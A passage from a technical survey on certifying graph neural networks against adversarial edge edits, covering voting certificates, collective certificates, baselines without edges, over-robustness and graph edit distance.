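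The number of parts $T$ sets the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. If the top class gets a share $a$ of the votes and the runner-up a share $b$, certifying $k$ edits takes about

$$T \ge \frac{2k}{a-b}$$

parts. For 10 edits and shares of 80% and 20%, this is 34. The shares have to be measured again for each $T$, because sparser parts usually make the vote less decisive. It may turn out that no value of $T$ is large enough to certify $k$ edits while leaving each part enough edges to be useful.

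The number of parts $T$ may depend on the number of nodes if the attacker can only edit edges. Xia and colleagues used 0.3 parts per atom on MUTAG and report certified accuracies of 90% for one edit and 54% for five. But a typical MUTAG molecule has 18 atoms, so it would get about five parts, which can certify at most two edits. The 54% figure therefore can't be right for the setting as described.

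The hash and $T$ have to be fixed in advance, for example using separate validation data. Trying several hashes or values of $T$ on each graph and keeping the one with the largest certificate would make the choice depend on the edges. An edit could then change the choice, and with it every vote, so the certificate would not be valid.

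## Judging and comparing reported certificates

A claim such as "certified against 10 edge changes" usually rests on a sound proof, but readers can misjudge it if they don't know which edits it counts or how well a much simpler model would do on the same test.

### Which edits, and whose budget

A certificate that covers attacks that make all ten edits at one node is much stronger than one with a tight local budget, but an abstract may describe both as "ten edge changes". Ten edits change only about 0.13% of the edges in Cora-ML, but at a node with three neighbours they can delete every link and add seven new ones.

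Schuchardt and colleagues measured the effect of a local budget, which limits the number of edge deletions at each node. They allowed an attacker 1,000 edge deletions on Cora-ML and measured the share of a smoothed GCN's predictions that were certified not to change. Limiting the attacker to one deletion per node more than doubled that share.

They also limited the number of nodes the attacker controls, and the attacker can change an edge only by controlling one of its ends. With at most 16 deletions per node and a fixed number of controlled nodes, the certified share stops falling once the global budget is large enough, because the other two limits already cap how many edges the attacker can change. This suits a fraudster with a fixed set of accounts, but not one who can open new accounts at will.

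Budgets that depend on a node's degree need particular care. The rule that Bojchevski and Günnemann used often gives nodes with few edges a budget of zero, so part of their robustness comes from the threat model rather than the network.

### One node or many at once

Suppose 50 nodes lie in ten separate groups of five, and edges in one group have no effect on the others. Each node's prediction is certified against one edge deletion but not against two, and an attacker may delete four edges anywhere. Individually, none of the nodes is certified against four deletions. But the attacker must delete at least two edges in a group to change any prediction there, so four deletions can change predictions in at most two groups, and at least 40 of the 50 predictions stay the same.

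The separate count gives 0 because it lets the attacker use a different edited graph against each node. A real attacker has to use one edited graph against all of them. A collective certificate takes this into account. For a set $T$ of nodes, the quantity of interest is

$$\min_{G' \in \mathcal{Q}(G)} \sum_{n\in T} \mathbf{1}\left[f_n(G') = f_n(G)\right],$$

the number of predictions that survive the worst single choice of edits. Computing it exactly is usually infeasible, so Schuchardt and colleagues build a lower bound from the nodes' ordinary certificates. For deletions, let $p_n$ be the smallest number that the certificate of node $n$ does not cover, and let $R_n$ be the set of edges that can influence $n$. The variable $b_e$ is 1 if the attacker deletes edge $e$, and $t_n$ is 1 if node $n$ counts as lost. With a budget of $k$ deletions, the problem is

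$$\min_{b,t}\ |T| - \sum_{n\in T} t_n \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{e\in R_n} b_e \ge p_n t_n,\quad \sum_e b_e \le k,\quad b_e, t_n \in \{0,1\}.$$

Under the first constraint, a node counts as lost only if at least $p_n$ of the deleted edges can influence it. The values $p_n$ can come from any method, and a better certificate for single nodes improves the collective one.

Solving this integer programme on Cora took between 0.24 seconds and 64 hours, depending on the number of deletions. Schuchardt and colleagues therefore let the variables take fractional values, which turns it into a linear programme. In the example with 50 nodes, an attacker with three deletions can endanger only one group, which leaves 45 predictions safe. With fractional values, the attacker can endanger one and a half groups, so the bound falls to 42.5. This guarantees at least 43 safe predictions, since the count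 must be a whole number. In their tests with edge deletions, the relaxation lowered the certified share by at most 4.3%.

The best-known result is that the average certifiable radius on Citeseer rose from 7 to 351. Those numbers refer to deleted node features, such as words in an abstract, and not to edges. The average is also an unusual one. With $\omega(r)$ as the share of predictions certified against $r$ edits, the formula is

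$$\bar r = \frac{\sum_r r\,\omega(r)}{\sum_r \omega(r)}.$$

Suppose the certified share drops from 100% to 1% at the first edit and stays at 1% up to 1,000 edits. The formula then gives 455, although 99% of the predictions have no guarantee against even one edit. An average of 351 therefore does not mean that a typical prediction withstands 351 edits.

A test on Cora-ML that allowed both feature and edge deletions is easier to interpret. The separate count certified half of the predictions against up to 6 feature deletions, while the collective certificate certified half against up to 39.

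A collective certificate guarantees how many predictions survive, but not which ones. In the example, the attacker can pick any two groups, so no individual node has a guarantee against four deletions. The result is useful to a platform that wants to limit its overall error rate but of little use to someone who cares about one account.

The method depends on edits having a limited reach, so it gives no improvement when the attacker can add edges anywhere. Later work relaxes this requirement. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2022) extends collective certificates to models in which every output depends on the whole input. It varies the noise strength across regions of the input based on how much each region matters for an output. *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* (2024) covers attackers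 who add new nodes. It deletes nodes and edges at random, so that messages from a new node often don't reach their target.

### Certified and correct

A classifier that assigns every node to the same class has 100% of its predictions certified against any number of edits, but its certified accuracy is only the share of nodes that belong to that class. Papers differ in which of these two figures they report.

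Schuchardt and colleagues report the share of predictions that are certified. In one test, a network with an aggregation rule designed to resist outliers had 88.3% certified against 21 feature deletions, compared with 76.9% for a GCN. These figures don't show which network had more predictions that were both certified and correct. If a model has accuracy $a$ and a certified share $c$, its certified accuracy lies between $a+c-1$ and the smaller of $a$ and $c$. With $c = 88.3\%$ and an accuracy of 80%, for example, certified accuracy could be from 68.3% to 80%.

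The upper limit alone can be enough to judge a reported certificate, as with Jin and colleagues' networks, which were at most 32% accurate on Enzymes.

A largest certified radius is also a figure to distrust when it is reported without the share of nodes or graphs certified at that radius. Li and colleagues report that their voting method PGNNCert tolerates a perturbation size of up to 25 on node classification data, using 50 parts, and up to 30 on graph classification data, using 60 parts. Both maximums are half the number of parts, and any model with the same number of parts and a unanimous vote would reach them. The certified accuracy at each budget is much more informative.

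### Comparison with a network that ignores edges

A constant classifier is easy to beat. A harder test is the one that Gosch and colleagues used for voting certificates, which is whether certified accuracy exceeds the accuracy of a network that ignores edges. They trained four networks on the same data, with labels for 30% of the nodes:

| Data set | No edges | GCN | Graph attention network | APPNP (PageRank averaging) |
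|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 74.0% | 78.8% | 77.0% | 85.1% |
| CiteSeer | 70.4% | 67.5% | 65.0% | 72.3% |
| Cora | 67.8% | 76.2% | 75.8% | 83.4% |
| PubMed | 73.1% | 83.7% | 79.0% | 87.5% |

Certified accuracy can't exceed ordinary accuracy. On CiteSeer, the GCN is less accurate than the network without edges even when there is no attack, so even a perfect certificate for this GCN would fall short of that network's accuracy. On Cora-ML, the GCN's certified accuracy could exceed that of the network without edges by less than five percentage points. The possible margin is larger for APPNP, at about 11 points on Cora-ML and 14 on PubMed.

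The baseline, a network without edges, has to be strong. Gosch and colleagues used a small one with eight hidden values. It reached 73.1% on PubMed, whereas Li and colleagues report 83% to 85% for PGNNCert with GCNs and no edits. With 50 parts, a PubMed node has on average only 0.09 neighbours in each part, so those GCNs must have classified most nodes from features alone. A larger network and a vote among 50 models may explain much of the difference. But when Gosch and colleagues reran the PGNNCert code on its own data split, the network without edges scored higher, so the results depend heavily on the setup. A fair comparison uses the same split and tunes both models equally.

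For molecules, the corresponding baseline is a network that receives the atoms but not the bonds.

### The gap to the best attack

For a given budget, the share of predictions that are robust lies between the share certified and the share that survives the best known attack. The difference between these two shares is the share of predictions whose robustness is unknown. It is zero for the PageRank certificate of Bojchevski and Günnemann when there are only local budgets, because that method either proves a prediction robust or returns edits that change it.

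The share of predictions that are neither certified nor changed by an attack shows what to work on. If 50% of predictions are certified and an attack changes 45%, a tighter bound could certify at most another 5%, so only a different model would help much. If the attack changes only 10%, 40% are undecided, and either the bound may be too loose or the attack too weak.

PGNNCert has a wide gap between its certified robustness and its measured robustness to attack. With 60 parts on Cora-ML, it can't certify a perturbation size above 30, but when Li and colleagues altered 40 edges and nodes with Mettack, accuracy fell only from 67.5% to 66.1%. This is weak evidence of robustness beyond the certificate, because Mettack doesn't take PGNNCert's vote into account.

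Gosch and colleagues explain that an attack designed for such a vote is hard to build because gradient-based attacks would have to differentiate through the division into parts and the training of many separate models. They cite results on images suggesting that voting certificates against changed labels are too cautious with few parts but nearly tight with many, and they expect something similar for graphs. If that is right, the small loss of accuracy under Mettack is better evidence that the attack is weak than that the certificate is too cautious.

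The attack and the certificate must also apply to the same classifier. A smoothing certificate covers only the majority vote over a GCN's predictions on randomly perturbed graphs, so it can't be compared with an attack on the GCN itself.

### When the prediction ought to change

More robustness is not always better, because an edit can change the right answer. In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) define over-robustness as a model keeping its prediction after the right answer has changed. To measure it, they needed graphs for which the right answer is known.

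They generated graphs of 1,000 nodes in two equally likely classes. The probability of an edge is 0.63% between nodes of the same class and 0.15% between nodes of different classes, so a node has about as many same-class and different-class neighbours as in Cora. Each node also has 21 random features, and $K$ sets how far apart the two classes' features are, in standard deviations. For each $K$, they generated ten graphs and added a new node to each graph 1,000 times.

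Since all the probabilities are known, Gosch and colleagues could compute the most likely class of a new node from its features, its edges and the labels of the other nodes. The rule that always picks this class is the Bayes classifier, and no other rule has a higher expected accuracy. They count the true class as changed when an edit changes the Bayes classifier's prediction.

Three added edges can change which class is more likely. An edge to a node of class A multiplies the odds for A by $0.63/0.15 = 4.2$, and an edge to a node of class B divides them by 4.2. Missing edges have almost no effect when the classes are equally large. Suppose a node has three neighbours in A and one in B, and its features favour A by 1.65 to 1, a typical value for $K=1$. The odds for A are then $4.2^2 \times 1.65 \approx 29$ to 1. Two new edges to B reduce them to 1.65 to 1, and a third makes B the more likely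 class, with a probability of 72%. A certificate against three edits would guarantee that the network still predicts A.

The next table shows how often the most likely class changed when the attacker added edges to nodes of the other class. The budget in the last row, a node's degree plus two, resembles the one in the original Nettack experiments.

| | $K=0.5$ | $K=1$ | $K=2$ | $K=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
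| Best accuracy from features alone | 59.0% | 68.4% | 83.4% | 99.3% |
| Best accuracy with edges | 90.3% | 91.7% | 94.7% | 99.8% |
| Class changes after 1 edit | 11.2% | 9.1% | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| Class changes after 3 edits | 53.8% | 46.8% | 28.8% | 1.7% |
| Class changes after degree + 2 edits | 100% | 99.4% | 80.5% | 9.1% |

When the edges carry most of the information, a few edits can change the right answer. At $K=1$, a network that kept its prediction under every set of three edits would be wrong on about 47% of these edited graphs, taking the Bayes classifier's answer as correct.

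All the graph neural networks tested were over-robust. At $K=0.5$, with as many edits allowed as the node has edges, 30.3% of a GCN's measured robustness lay beyond the point where the true class changes. This was under a deliberately weak attack that links the target to nodes of the other class with similar features; under Nettack, the share was 11.4%. Combining the GCN with label propagation, which also uses the known labels of other nodes, reduced the 30.3% to 20.9% without lowering accuracy.

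Nobody knows the Bayes classifier for real graphs, so the evidence there is indirect. On Cora-ML, a GCN's median prediction for nodes with one neighbour withstood more than ten edits from a version of the weak attack, though a stronger attack would have needed fewer edits to change it. Gosch and colleagues suspect over-robustness among the most robust nodes.

A certificate guarantees only that the prediction is stable, so these results don't refute any certificate. Certified accuracy compares the prediction with the original label, so it describes accuracy under attack only if the edits leave the label unchanged.

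Whether a change to the edges should change the prediction depends on where the change comes from. In the synthetic graphs, each node gets its label first and its edges afterwards, so adding edges later changes the evidence about the label but not the label itself. Similarly, a fraudster who fakes links to honest users is still a fraudster, and the platform wants the prediction to stay the same. But if a criminal takes over an honest account and links it to fraudulent ones, the prediction should change. Gosch and colleagues mention that label propagation helps in this second case.

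Stability can cause errors even in the first case. The fraudster's edited neighbourhood may look exactly like an honest newcomer's, and a model that still predicts fraud for the fraudster will then also predict it for the newcomer. Gosch and colleagues prove that accuracy and robustness need not conflict for a newly added node if robustness is required only up to the point where the Bayes classifier's prediction changes. Past that point, a larger certified radius means more errors on ordinary graphs that look like edited ones.

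### Renumbered nodes and unequal costs

Deleting all three edges of the path 1–2–3–4 and adding 1–3, 1–4 and 2–4 gives the path 3–1–4–2. This takes six edits, one for every pair of nodes, but the shape is the same. If the graph represents a molecule with four identical atoms, it still represents the same molecule after the edits.

Graph edit distance avoids this problem because it is the smallest number of edits needed to turn one graph into the other when the nodes can be renumbered freely. The distance between the two paths is therefore 0. Deciding whether this distance is below a given number is NP-hard, so it looks like a poor basis for a certificate.

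*Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* shows that most existing certificates also hold for graph edit distance. This applies when renumbering the nodes of a model's input only reorders its outputs, as in ordinary message-passing networks. If a certificate covers an edited graph $G'$, the model then gives the same answers on every renumbered version of $G'$ as on the original graph, apart from their order. A certificate for $k$ edits under a fixed numbering is therefore also a certificate for graph edit distance $k$, and there is no need to compute the distance.

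Smoothing keeps the output independent of how the nodes are numbered if the noise treats all nodes alike. A voting scheme that hashes node numbers loses this independence, so its certificate for ten edits holds only if every node keeps its number.

The same paper lets additions and deletions count differently toward the distance, so a certified distance may not be a number of edits. In the smoothing example with a deletion probability of 0.9 and 95% of the vote, the certified distance was 6 when every edit counted the same. If an addition counts as 4 and a deletion as 1, the same vote gives a certified distance of 21, which allows at most five additions. Two certified distances are comparable only if they count additions and deletions the same way.

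In tests on Cora-ML with a smoothed GCN, raising the cost of additions increased certified accuracy considerably, while raising the cost of deletions had almost no effect. The paper takes this as a sign that additions are more effective at changing predictions. The noise also favours this outcome, because it deleted edges with probability 0.8 and added them with probability 0.001. At these settings, a prediction with 95% of the vote is certified against ten deletions but only two additions, for any network.

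### The routes side by side

The radii in the last column belong to different models, graphs and threat models, so a larger number doesn't indicate a better method.

| Route | Models covered | Edits covered | Certainty | Cost | Example of a radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling distance | Networks whose output a fixed-size sample can estimate | Random additions; chosen edits if degrees are bounded | Certain for chosen edits, on average for random ones | One proof for all graphs | One random edge per 390,000 nodes (5-profile, tolerance 0.1) |
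| Counting affected nodes | Message passing with a mean readout | Any, if few nodes are hubs | Certain | Counting nearby nodes | 199 edits (10,000 nodes, degree at most 4, two sum layers) |
| Lipschitz constant in tree mover's distance | GIN with known Lipschitz constants | Additions and deletions | Certain | One formula | 99 deletions (same graph size and degrees, mean readout, constants with product 1) |
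| Bounds from trained weights | A few small architectures | Deletions, and for some models additions | Certain | Seconds, or hours for additions with a global budget | No single figure; often a share of nodes under degree-based budgets |
| Exact search | Up to about four layers and 32 hidden values | Deletions; additions on small graphs or from a short list | Certain if the solver's arithmetic is correct | Fractions of a second to minutes, sometimes no answer | 0 to 3 deletions for 96% of the Cora nodes known to have a harmful set |
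| Random edge noise | Any, but only its vote | Additions and deletions, with separate limits | Usually 95% to 99.9% confidence | 1,000 to a million runs | 6 additions or 21 deletions (95% of the vote, deletion probability 0.9) |
| Voting over parts, edits after training | Any, but only its vote | Additions and deletions | Certain | One run per part | At most 15 edits with 30 parts |
| Voting over parts, edits to training data | Any with deterministic training, but only its vote | Additions and deletions | Certain | One trained model per part | 12 edits for 58.8% of Cora-ML test nodes (60 parts) |
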